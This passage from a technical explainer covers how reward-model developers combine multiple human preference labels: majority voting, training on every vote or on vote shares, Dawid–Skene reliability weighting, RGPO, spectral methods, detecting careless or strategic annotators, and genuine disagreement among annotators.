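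For the targeted version, Chen and colleagues labelled 10,000 examples once and trained a model on them. They then bought two more labels for each of the 1,000 examples on which the model had the highest loss, since the first label looked doubtful there. This did slightly better than single labels on every task. When they chose the 1,000 examples at random instead, the one model they tested did worse on all four tasks than it did with 12,000 single labels.

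Voting could help only a little on these tasks. Even gold labels, which cost far more than the budget allowed, added only 0.5 to 1.5 points over single labels. Preference labels are probably noisier, which makes majority voting more useful. But if the noise consists of random flips, three votes on one pair are still never as useful as single labels on three new pairs.

### Training on every vote

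Majority voting discards information, since votes of 13–12 and 25–0 produce the same label. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2026) works out the effect of this loss. In its basic model, each example has a feature vector $x$, and each of $m$ labellers independently answers "yes" with probability $\sigma(\langle \theta^*, x\rangle)$, where all labellers share the weights $\theta^*$. If $x$ is the difference between the features of two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward, so the results carry over to preference labels.

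Cheng and colleagues compared logistic regression on all the votes with logistic regression on the majority labels. They tracked the direction of the estimated weights separately from their length. The direction determines which response ranks higher, and the length sets the size of the margins.

Training on majority labels makes the weight vector too long. If 60% of annotators prefer response 1, it wins a majority of 25 votes 85% of the time, so the model learns a preference probability of 85% instead of 60%. The learned margin is 1.71, about four times the correct margin of 0.41. This inflation grows in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of votes. Training on every vote gives the correct length.

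The inflation is moderate at the number of votes per pair that preference datasets usually have. On close pairs, a majority vote over three labels multiplies the margin by 1.5, and a vote over five multiplies it by 1.9. A developer could correct most of the inflation by strengthening the KL penalty.

Majority labels also give a less precise estimate of the direction. The variance of the estimate falls in proportion to $1/m$ when the model uses every vote, but typically only $1/\sqrt{m}$ when it uses majority labels. Quadrupling the number of labellers therefore cuts the variance to a quarter with every vote and to a half with majority labels.

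A majority label gives the model information only when the outcome of the vote was in doubt. With $m$ votes, the outcome is in doubt only if the true margin is within roughly $1/\sqrt{m}$ of zero, which is the case for only about $1/\sqrt{m}$ of the examples. For the rest, extra votes just confirm the label. The full vote counts are still informative for those examples, since 18–7 and 23–2 indicate different margins.

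The gap therefore nearly vanishes when almost every example is close to a coin flip, and it widens as more examples become easy. With enough easy examples, majority labels can become so consistent that some set of weights predicts all of them correctly. Logistic regression then has no finite solution, because scaling up those weights always reduces the loss.

Nobody can correct the inflation using a dataset that contains only the majority labels. Cheng and colleagues prove that weights of any length can produce the same labels if the number of voters and the curve relating margins to votes also change.

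### When the labelling model is wrong

The arguments so far for using every vote rely on the assumption that votes follow the logistic curve. Random flips break that assumption, because at a flip rate of 10% even the easiest pairs get only 90% correct votes.

If a model trains on every vote, each easy pair pulls the weights in some direction because the votes never match the logistic curve's prediction. These pulls cancel across many different pairs, but more votes on the same pair only measure the mismatch more precisely, so beyond some point extra labellers stop improving the estimate. Majority voting turns 90% agreement on an easy pair into nearly 100%, which matches the prediction, and its variance keeps falling at the $1/\sqrt{m}$ rate. Cheng and colleagues conclude that majority voting makes sense when nobody can model the labelling process correctly.

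The analysis also assumes that the part of the features unrelated to the score varies independently of it. Otherwise, a wrong curve can bias the ranking itself, as random flips did for responses A to D in the earlier example. With enough data, it is better to estimate the curve and then refit the model on every vote, which restores the $1/m$ rate. The same approach works for annotators of unequal skill if each person's reliability is estimated well.

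The experiments cover conditions in which, in theory, training on every vote should work better than majority voting. The BlueBirds dataset has 108 photographs of two similar blue bird species, and 39 crowd workers labelled each photograph. Cheng and colleagues fitted both methods with between 1 and 35 labellers and repeated this 100 times. Training on every vote gave more accurate and better-calibrated predictions.

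On CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each of 10,000 small images, they first saw little difference, because more than 80% of the images had unanimous labels. When they restricted the test to 441 images with at most 90% agreement, they found the same advantage as before. In both experiments the error rate counts disagreements with individual labellers, so it measures how well a model predicts people's votes, which is not quite the same as how well it identifies the true species or object.

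The last experiment used the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10 and simulated labellers of adjustable skill. Training on every vote beat majority voting and two standard methods that weight annotators by estimated reliability. The simulated labellers followed the assumed curve exactly, so this was the best case for using every vote. Majority voting did not come first in any of the three experiments, and the evidence that it is robust to a wrong model is mathematical.

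In *To Aggregate or Not?*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022) first assumed that errors depend only on the true class, which is closer to careless clicking. Combining votes lowers the share of wrong labels but leaves fewer labels to learn from. Wei and colleagues compared worst-case bounds on the resulting error and found that separate labels do better when the noise is high or the annotators are few. The Condorcet formula shows why. When each annotator is wrong 40% of the time, a majority vote of three still leaves 35% of labels wrong, a small improvement for the loss of the individual votes. With nine annotators who are each wrong 20% of the time, only 2% of labels remain wrong.

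Their simulations on CIFAR-10 matched this pattern, but CIFAR-10 has ten classes and a preference label has two options. On two-class datasets, Wei and colleagues found that combining votes tended to work better, and they suggest that voting removes more noise when there are only two answers. Even with 40% noise and three annotators, where their theory should favour separate labels, separate labels did not always do better with the ordinary loss. They scored 2.5 points higher on a credit dataset but 3.9 points lower on a breast-cancer dataset.

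Wei and colleagues present their evidence from real annotators as stronger than it is. CIFAR-10N has three human labels per image, about 18% of them wrong. Training on the separate labels gave 89.77% accuracy, against 89.52% for the majority label. Across three loss functions the difference had a p-value of 0.708, so it could easily be chance. Wei and colleagues treat p-values above 0.05 as a reason to reject the hypothesis of no difference, which is backwards. On CIFAR-10H, where fewer labels are wrong, majority voting was better by a statistically significant margin, leading by 0.3 to 2.3 points at 15 or more votes per image.

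Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, got the opposite result on CIFAR-10H, with 86.9% accuracy from the full distribution of votes and 85.7% from majority labels. Gaps of this size seem to depend on the details of training, and accuracy gives no clear reason to prefer either method. Calibration does favor the full distribution, since the average gap between confidence and accuracy in the same experiment was 1.9 percentage points with the full distribution and 7.0 with majority labels.

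### Vote shares as targets

The simplest way to keep all the votes is to train on their proportions. If a share $s$ of annotators preferred response 1, and $d$ is the reward model's margin in favour of that response, the loss for the pair becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -\big[s \log \sigma(d) + (1-s)\log \sigma(-d)\big].$$

A target between 0 and 1, such as $s$, is a soft label, and a target of 0 or 1, which marks a single winner, is a hard label. Averaging the ordinary loss over the individual votes gives the same expression as using $s$ as the target. Training on vote shares is therefore the same as training on every vote, if each pair has equal weight.

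The upward push on the margin is $s - \sigma(d)$. At a margin of zero, the push is 0.5 for a 5–0 vote and 0.1 for a 3–2 vote. Once the margin for the 3–2 pair passes 0.41, the push turns negative and lowers the margin. With majority labels, both pairs are treated as 5–0, so training keeps raising both margins.

| Vote | Share | Margin that fits the share | Margin after adding one vote to each side | Chance the majority is right at 25% random flips |
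|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 60% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 75% |
| 4–1 | 80% | 1.39 | 0.92 | 96% |
| 5–0 | 100% | no limit | 1.79 | 99.6% |

Raw vote shares are unreliable when there are few votes. If 80% of all annotators would prefer a response, five randomly chosen annotators will all prefer it about a third of the time, and the loss will then push the margin up without limit. A common correction adds one imaginary vote to each side, so that 5–0 becomes 6–1 and 50–0 becomes 51–1. *VPO* (Cho, Park and Lee, 2024) likewise turns the vote counts into an estimated probability and uses it as the DPO target, so that the loss treats contested pairs differently from obvious ones.

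The last column of the table shows that the right target depends on why people disagreed. If the pair has a correct answer and the two dissenters made mistakes, the target for a 3–2 vote should be 75%, the chance that the majority is right. If the annotators have different tastes, the target should be 60%, the natural estimate of the share of people who prefer the majority's choice. The vote count is the same in both cases, so the developer has to decide which explanation is closer to the truth.

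*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes another way to use soft labels in the loss, a version of DPO in which the label scales the gradient. A label of 0.95 leaves the gradient almost unchanged, and a label of 0.55 makes it very small, so contested pairs have little influence on the policy.

With few votes, it may help to show the model one vote at a time. In another experiment on CIFAR-10H, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh drew five votes per image and compared training on the vote shares with training on a single vote that changed with each pass through the data. Both methods minimise the same loss on average. Measured against the full distribution of human votes, the loss was 0.586 with the shares, 0.565 when they cycled through the votes and 0.560 when they picked votes at random. The advantage of changing votes was largest for images whose five votes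 were unrepresentative, presumably because the added randomness makes those votes harder to memorise. They did only five training runs per setting, too few for any single comparison to remain significant after correction for the number of tests.

Soft labels have a further limit in reward modelling. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that a Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the margin between the two answers' rewards. A pair of equally dull answers and a pair that sharply divides people can both get a 50–50 vote, and the model gives both pairs a margin of zero.

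### What dataset builders do

Methods that rely on repeated labels can't be used on most large preference datasets, because most comparisons in them have a single label. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two judgments per response, and in one of its four sources only a small subset of the comparisons had them.

When an item has several votes, developers usually reduce them to a single hard label. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), a survey of how AI developers combine people's judgments, describes this as the more common approach. The label is usually chosen by majority or plurality, sometimes with extra weight for reliable annotators, according to the survey. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) also call the majority vote standard for reward models.

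MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two of the better-known datasets, were originally released with only the combined judgments, not the individual votes. MultiPref has four annotators for each of about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, from Nvidia, has three to five for each of about 12,000. HelpSteer2 also left out pairs with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues later released the individual votes for both with the help of the datasets' creators. Nvidia's later HelpSteer3-Preference keeps only the three votes closest to one another, which removes more dissent than a majority vote does.

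### Tests on reward models

Zhang and colleagues used those individual votes to compare two Bradley–Terry reward models for each dataset, one trained on majority labels and the other on every annotator's label. Both started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They then counted how often each model agreed with the individual annotators on 500 held-out pairs.

| | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, every vote | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, every vote |
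|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.3% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 67.8% |
| Average confidence, agreed preferences | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Average confidence, agreed ties | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |

The majority models were slightly more accurate, but with 500 test pairs, gaps of 1.5 and 0.5 points could be chance. They were also more confident, as Cheng and colleagues' theory predicts. On agreed preferences, their average confidence corresponds to a margin about 1.9 times that of the every-vote model on MultiPref and 1.2 times on HelpSteer2. The predicted ratio is 1.5 for close pairs with three or four voters, so the results roughly fit the theory, though average confidence is only a rough guide to the typical margin.

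The extra confidence did the most harm on ties. When most annotators had called a MultiPref pair a tie, the majority model still gave its preferred response a 66% chance of winning, compared with 58% for the every-vote model. Training on every vote lowered the model's confidence overall, but it did not teach the model which pairs were contested. Zhang and colleagues tested whether small margins identified the pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the every-vote models scored 0.438 on MultiPref and 0.489 on HelpSteer2, and the majority models did about as badly.

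*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) extracts more information from the same MultiPref votes by using agreement to measure how strong a preference is. Its loss compares pairs with one another and pushes the model to give a larger margin to the pairs annotators agreed on more. Only the order of agreement matters, so the method doesn't require a 3–1 vote to correspond to any particular probability. For a pair with nothing to compare it with, the loss reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

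This raised the score on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, by an average of 3.0 points over the ordinary loss across 30 training runs. It also matched the ordinary loss's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Random strength rankings did not improve the benchmark score, so the gain came from the votes, not the form of the loss. Asking annotators whether their preference was slight or clear raised the score by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

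A developer who already has several votes per pair should therefore keep them, since the majority label discards information about how the pairs rank by agreement. Whether to pay for several votes per pair is a separate question, because 7,000 pairs with four votes each require 28,000 judgments, nearly three times as many as 10,000 pairs with one vote each. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Kaufmann and colleagues trained a reward model on 40,000 pairs with one vote each to compare with 10,000 pairs with four.

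## Estimating how reliable each annotator is

Repeated labels also show who disagrees with whom, which majority voting ignores. Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. Their majority vote is right 79% of the time, so the developer would do better to follow only the most accurate annotator. But the developer has to identify that annotator, usually without correct answers to check against.

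### The Dawid–Skene model

The statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed the standard solution in 1979. Their model assumes that each pair $i$ has an unobserved correct label $t$, and that label $t$ is correct on a share $\pi_t$ of all pairs. Each annotator $j$ has a confusion matrix, whose entry $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the probability that $j$ records $k$ when the correct label is $t$. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts from a guess at the correct labels, often the majority vote. It then alternates between estimating the matrices by counting how often each annotator records each label, given the current guess, and using the matrices to work out which labels are probably correct.

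The expectation step computes the probability that $t$ is the correct label for pair $i$, given every recorded label $y_{ij}$ on that pair:

$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} \pi_{t'} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}}.$$

The maximisation step re-estimates the matrices and the shares from those probabilities, where $N$ is the number of pairs and the sums for annotator $j$ run over the pairs that $j$ labelled:

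$$C^{(j)}_{tk} \leftarrow \frac{\sum_i \gamma_{it}\,\mathbb{1}[y_{ij}=k]}{\sum_i \gamma_{it}}, \qquad \pi_t \leftarrow \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \gamma_{it}.$$

This step counts correct answers in fractions. If response 1 has an 80% chance of being the better one, an annotator who picked it gets credit for 0.8 of a correct answer. Each round of EM fits the recorded labels at least as well as the last, but EM can settle on a solution that is only locally the best, so the result can depend on the starting guess.

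With two options, equal priors and annotators who are equally accurate whichever response is better, the expectation step becomes a weighted vote. A vote from an annotator with accuracy $a$ counts

$$\log\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

An annotator who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. If five 60% annotators disagree with one 90% annotator, their combined weight is 2.03, so the 90% annotator's choice still wins, but it has only a 54% chance of being right. Six 60% annotators would outweigh the 90% annotator. An annotator who guesses at random has a weight of zero, and one who is right 40% of the time has a weight of −0.41, so their vote counts as evidence for the other response.

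### What the estimates depend on

It may seem odd that anyone can measure accuracy without correct answers, but agreement rates contain the information. Call the three annotators from the opening example Ana (90%), Ben and Cleo (60% each). Ana agrees with each of the others on 58% of pairs, and they agree with each other on 52%. Applying the earlier agreement formula, $(2a-1)(2b-1) = 2A-1$, to all three pairings yields, for Ana,

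$$(2a-1)^2 = \frac{0.16 \times 0.16}{0.04} = 0.64,$$

which gives $a = 0.9$. Two annotators would leave one equation with two unknowns. As Ibrahim and colleagues explain, three who label enough of the same pairs can identify the full model under mild conditions.

Estimating accuracy from agreement can require many labels. If Ben and Cleo label the same 500 pairs, their measured agreement has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. If they agreed on 54% of pairs instead of 52%, Ana's estimated accuracy would fall to 78%, and at 51% it would exceed 100%. The number of labels needed also grows with the number of annotators and with the square of the number of options, so developers with little data often estimate a single accuracy for each person instead of a whole matrix.

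The calculation also requires that annotators' errors be independent once the correct label is fixed. If Ben copies Cleo, they agree on every pair, and the same equations put both at 100% and Ana at 58%. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a partial remedy that groups annotators whose answers are correlated and combines the votes within each group first. In their simulation with 80 annotators in four groups, this beat both majority voting and ordinary EM.

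The equation for Ana has a second solution, $2a-1 = -0.8$, in which she is right 10% of the time and the others 40%. In general, reversing the correct label on every pair and adjusting everyone's confusion matrix to match gives another solution that predicts exactly the same votes, so collecting more labels can't show which one is correct. Developers choose between them by assuming that most annotators do better than chance, or by finding one person who certainly does.

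A coordinated majority defeats the method because it makes this assumption false. Suppose six of nine annotators always choose the longer response, and length has nothing to do with quality. The hidden label that best explains the votes is then "longer", so EM rates the six as nearly perfect. It treats the three honest annotators as if they were guessing and gives their votes no weight. Majority voting would produce the same wrong labels, but it wouldn't also rate the six as reliable. An innocent shared habit, such as not clicking links, has the same effect on the pairs it affects. A set of pairs with trusted answers would expose the problem if it included the kind of pair that annotators get wrong.

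Estimating annotator reliability improves accuracy considerably when the assumptions hold well enough. Ibrahim and colleagues compare the methods on three datasets labelled by paid crowd workers. Compared with majority voting, EM cut the error rate from 34.85% to 30.02% on judgments of whether documents are relevant to a search, from 21.29% to 12.03% on the bluebird photographs, and from 10.31% to 7.25% on inference between sentences. These tasks have correct answers, but preference comparisons may not.

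### Reliability scores in preference training

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, ICML 2026) applies the model to language-model training in a method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). RGPO uses three labels (first response better, tie, second response better), so each annotator has a three-by-three confusion matrix. An annotator's reliability score $q_j$ is the average of the matrix's diagonal, and pure guessing would score about 0.33. After running EM, RGPO takes the most probable label for each pair and discards the pairs it labels as ties.

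It then weights the remaining pairs by consensus. Leaving out tie votes, let $P$ be the share of the total reliability score that belongs to annotators who chose response 1. The consensus weight is one minus the entropy of that split:

$$s = 1 + P\log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2(1-P).$$

A unanimous pair gets a score $s$ of 1, an even split gets 0, and a 3–1 vote among equally reliable annotators gets 0.19. RGPO multiplies each pair's DPO loss by $\tfrac12\big(\tanh(s/\lambda)+1\big)$, where $\lambda$ controls how steeply the multiplier rises with $s$. The multiplier is never below one half, so a unanimous pair counts at most twice as much as an evenly split one.

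Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on MultiPref, which has 227 annotators, and on HelpSteer2. They trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with DPO and two variants: SimPO, which drops the reference model, and IPO, which pushes the margin towards a fixed target. The baselines combined the votes without reliability weights. The table gives length-corrected win rates, in per cent, against an older GPT-4 model on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark.

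| Training data and loss | Llama, baseline | Llama, RGPO | Qwen, baseline | Qwen, RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.55 | 38.30 | 50.82 | 51.95 |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.45 | 63.29 | 73.09 | 80.05 |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.04 | 42.94 | 54.56 | 55.82 |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.78 | 31.82 | 44.34 | 46.42 |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.62 | 40.32 | 31.01 | 38.46 |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.72 | 38.78 | 47.56 | 48.19 |

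RGPO scored higher in all twelve comparisons, and eight of the differences were statistically significant. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, it scored higher in ten. The largest gains came with SimPO on HelpSteer2, where ordinary training had produced very poor results. Qwen scored 49.12 before this training, and all six Qwen models trained on HelpSteer2 scored lower.

It is less clear that the gains come from knowing which annotators are reliable. RGPO labels 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% for the unweighted vote, so it trains on about 7,400 pairs instead of 9,200 and presumably drops many contested ones. With Llama and DPO on MultiPref, the consensus weight alone raised the win rate by only 0.2 points, and the estimated labels alone raised it by 1.9. As a control, Huang and colleagues removed the pairs that annotators had said they were least confident about, which raised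 the win rate by 0.5 points. A closer control would remove the pairs on which annotators were most evenly split, without estimating anyone's reliability.

RGPO also helped on HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its annotators. Huang and colleagues used each vote's position in the record as a stand-in for a person, and they argue that scores differ systematically between positions. But if RGPO works about as well without knowing who cast each vote, filtering seems a simpler explanation for the improvement than weighting annotators.

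On MultiPref, the reliability scores average 0.646, and the lowest mostly belong to annotators who labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate. Huang and colleagues say that the scores account for the difficulty of the pairs, but the model has no term for difficulty, so an annotator who happens to receive many close pairs will look less reliable than an equally careful one who receives easy pairs. Ibrahim and colleagues describe extensions that also estimate each item's difficulty, but these require more parameters.

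### Reading reliability from an eigenvector

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) estimates reliability without EM. Its spectral method records each vote as +1 or −1 and computes the covariance between every two annotators' votes. If errors are independent, this covariance is proportional to $(2a-1)(2b-1)$, the product in the agreement formula. The leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix therefore gives each annotator a weight roughly proportional to $2a-1$, and the sign of the weighted sum of votes is the label.

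These weights differ less between annotators than log-odds weights do. An annotator at 90% counts four times as much as one at 60%, rather than 5.4 times, so five annotators at 60% would now outvote one at 90%. The difference rarely matters much, because the two rules disagree only when the vote is close.

Chhan and colleagues simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 people, 100 of each size, comparing clips of a walking robot. Individual error rates were mostly between 15% and 40%. The spectral labels were more accurate than majority labels in about 90% of the crowds, usually by less than four percentage points. The advantage was larger when members' skill varied more. For one crowd with an advantage of about four points, robots trained on the spectral labels outperformed those trained on majority labels in all three tasks. For another crowd, where the two methods were about equally accurate, training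 results differed little.

Every simulated person labelled every pair, which rarely happens in real datasets, and none of them shared a bias. A related eigenvector method did worse than majority voting on all three crowdsourced datasets above, with an error rate in the worst case of 49%, against 10% for majority voting.

In another simulation, 11 people wanted a robot to run forward and four wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the method gave the minority negative weights, so it counted their votes backwards. So the weights can reveal a minority, but they can't distinguish people with a different goal from people who are bad at judging the majority's goal. Later, when the robot did both well, the groups stopped disagreeing and the weights no longer separated them.

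### When each pair has one label

When each pair has only one label, annotators never overlap and none of these methods work, so the developer has to collect extra information about each annotator. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare two ways of doing so in *How Humans Help LLMs*. They assume that an annotator judges a share $\eta$ of pairs carefully and answers the rest at random.

One way to estimate an annotator's reliability is to have an expert label some of the same pairs. The annotator then agrees with the expert at a rate of $\tfrac12(1+\bar c\,\eta)$, where $\bar c$ measures how predictably careful people and the expert favour the same response. Suppose that on every pair, 70% of careful people prefer the same response and the expert is no more predictable than they are. Then $\bar c$ is 0.16, so a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert 58.0% of the time, and one who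 is careful on 80% of pairs ($\eta=0.8$) agrees 56.4% of the time. Telling these two annotators apart with a 5% chance of error either way would take about 10,000 expert labels.

Real datasets contain some clearer pairs, and a better test could give those more weight. Even so, Liu and colleagues calculate that an ideal test, which uses the true share of people who prefer each response, would need 100 to 500 checked labels per annotator on three of their four datasets. If each annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, that is 10% to 50% of a week's labels, so it might be just as practical for the experts to do the labelling themselves.

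The alternative is to show annotators some pairs twice. If careful annotators contradict themselves on a share $\delta/2$ of repeated pairs, the rate of consistent answers is $\tfrac12\big(1+(1-\delta)\eta\big)$. With $\delta = 0.1$, the same two annotators are consistent 95% and 86% of the time, and about 110 repeats are enough to tell them apart. Repeats are more informative than expert checks whenever $1-\delta$ exceeds $\bar c$.

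Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 68% of their choices after three days. If they were all trying, $\delta$ is 0.64, which is larger than the small value Liu and colleagues expect, and the number of repeats needed rises to about 1,900. Consistency is also easy to fake, since somebody who always picks the longer response will pass every test. Paying a bonus for consistency would encourage people to adopt such a rule.

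Liu and colleagues compare an all-or-nothing bonus with pay that rises steadily with the measured score. They measure how far each scheme falls short of the ideal case, in which the company could observe effort directly. Quadrupling the number of checks cuts that shortfall to a quarter under rising pay but only roughly halves it under the all-or-nothing bonus.

Chatbot users who click on the better of two answers are harder to check, since the company can't choose their questions or ask them twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose drawing the two answers from models of unequal strength. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's answer on a share $\mu$ of questions, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ picks it with probability

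$$\tfrac12 + \eta\,\big(\mu - \tfrac12\big).$$

A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive, if attentive users pick it with probability $\mu = 0.6$, or mostly careless, if $\mu = 1$. To tell these cases apart, Cai and Li have experts label a few dozen comparisons to estimate $\mu$, then use EM to infer each user's attentiveness.

They simulated 400 users with 50 labels each, using a reward model in place of careful judgment, and trained a model with DPO after dropping the fifth of users estimated to be least attentive. In one set of tests, filtering raised the trained model's win rate over its starting point from 60% to 64% when $\mu$ was 0.74, and from 58% to 64% when $\mu$ was 0.98. When both answers came from the same model, filtering left the win rate at 59%, although filtering by the users' true attentiveness would have raised it to 67%.

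Real users may not all share the same $\mu$, as the method assumes. Someone who asks only easy questions, which both models answer well, will choose each model about equally often and look careless. A careful reader who likes the weaker model's shorter answers will also look careless. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account.

### Annotators who want to steer the result

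The unreliable annotators discussed so far have been careless, mistaken or following a simple rule. Others may care about what the trained model will do and answer to influence it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that estimate a separate reward for each annotator and then choose the policy with the highest total reward across annotators.

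Suppose one labeller values only detail and another values only brevity. Policy A offers 0.5 of each, and policy B offers 0.75 of detail and no brevity. If both labellers are honest, A wins with a total benefit of 1 to B's 0.75. If the first labeller pretends to dislike brevity as much as they like detail, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75, so B wins. The first labeller's benefit then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, but the true total falls from 1 to 0.75.

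The damage can be far greater. Suppose ten labellers each mildly value accuracy, and an eleventh very slightly prefers a policy that is useless to the others. That policy also uses many exclamation marks, which nobody cares about. If the eleventh labeller pretends to care about exclamation marks ten times as strongly as each of the others cares about accuracy, the useless policy wins. In the Bradley–Terry model, more consistent answers imply a stronger preference, so a labeller can exaggerate just by answering with perfect consistency.

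Kleine Buening and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) describe the result as "arbitrarily large misalignment" with the labellers' collective welfare. They prove this worst case for one method, Pessimistic Social Welfare. In ordinary reward modelling, which pools everyone's labels, a labeller who supplies one label in a thousand has less room to exaggerate. Reliability weights might catch the labeller who loves exclamation marks, whose answers match nobody else's. They would not catch somebody who labels honestly except on one topic, because the Dawid–Skene model gives each person a single confusion matrix for all pairs. That person's honest labels would increase the weight given to their false ones.

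A method is strategyproof if honest answers are every labeller's best choice, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ labellers, any strategyproof method can end up with only $1/k$ of the best achievable welfare, however much data it has. The proof uses Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem that a strategyproof voting rule with three or more possible outcomes must either always follow one fixed voter or never choose some of the outcomes. If the method follows one labeller out of ten, that person's favourite policy may be worthless to the other nine, even when a different policy would have almost fully satisfied all ten. Picking the labeller at random doesn't help when each has a different favourite and all share the same second choice.

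They also propose a method that avoids this bound under extra assumptions. It estimates how much each labeller values each feature of a response, takes the median across labellers for every feature, and chooses the policy that does best under a pessimistic estimate that accounts for the remaining uncertainty. Exaggeration achieves little because a labeller already above the median can't raise it by claiming a higher value. The amount a labeller can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of labels per person.

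The guarantee requires that a policy can raise or lower each feature independently of the others, which is doubtful for language, where more detail usually means less brevity. It also requires many labels. One part of the bound on lost welfare grows as $k/\sqrt{n}$, so if the number of labellers doubles, each must provide four times as many labels to keep that part constant.

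## Disagreement that is not error

Methods that estimate reliability give less weight to annotators who often disagree with the rest. This weighting makes sense if every comparison has one correct label, but if people want different things, it reduces the minority's influence on training.

Zhang and colleagues used the individual votes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to study how often annotators diverge. They counted a pair as diverging when annotators picked different winners and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. That was true of 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators on both sides thought their choice was significantly better.

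The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. The table shows how often each applied. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to about 160%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
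| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| One kind of refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Answering against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Some of these pairs have no correct winner. One prompt asks for a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", and both responses are passable nonsense verse. Another asks whether gold or silver makes a better gift, and the two answers are 356 and 53 words long.

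Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes, but their table is weaker evidence for this than it looks. None of its ten causes is a mistake by an annotator. The last row covers mistakes in the responses, which some annotators notice and others miss. If a careless annotator clicked at random on a pair whose responses differed in length, a researcher reading the pair later would probably attribute the disagreement to length. Annotators' mistakes alone could also produce this much disagreement. Four annotators who each err on 16% of pairs, the rate implied by InstructGPT's agreement figures, would split on half of all pairs even if every pair had a correct answer.

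### Decisive scores for contested pairs

Ordinary reward models don't capture this disagreement, whatever its cause. Small margins failed to identify contested pairs in Zhang and colleagues' own Bradley–Terry models and in two much larger public ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 0.494 and Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron scored 0.400. Nemotron's margins therefore tended to be wider on contested pairs than on agreed ones.

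A regression model that predicts HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores put the two responses in a pair 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed, and 1.34 points apart when they strongly favoured opposite responses. A policy trained on these scores would get nearly as much reward for taking one side of a contested question as for giving an answer that everyone prefers.

Language models that act as judges have the same problem. One judge picked a winner on 73.1% of the MultiPref pairs that annotators agreed on and on 76.0% of the strongly contested ones. Zhang and colleagues also examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests. In 21 of them the dispute was over whether to answer or refuse. The benchmark's judge preferred the answer every time, so a developer who had deliberately chosen a cautious policy would lose points on all 21.

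### What pooling does to a divided population

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and no one makes a mistake. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so it wins every majority vote it is in. B gets 40% of the votes against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, while A averages 60% and C averages 20%. Ranking by this average is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores candidates by their position on each ballot. B wins under this rule because its average position is 1.6, compared with 1.8 for A.

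A single Bradley–Terry reward fitted to the pooled votes also puts B first. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that such a reward ranks responses by Borda count if annotators compare every pair equally often. At the lowest loss, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Predicted wins rise with the score, so the response with the most wins gets the highest score. In the example, the fitted scores are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The model predicts that 58% of people would choose B over A, but 60% actually choose A.

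If the developer first reduces each pair to its majority label, A wins all its comparisons and comes first. So the choice between majority labels and individual votes affects precision and calibration when people share one set of preferences, and can determine what the policy produces when their preferences differ. The ranking also depends on how often annotators compare each pair. If they compare B with C less than a third as often as each of the other two pairs, A comes first even with individual votes.

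The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 60% claimed to like B least, B would win only 40% of its votes and A would come first.

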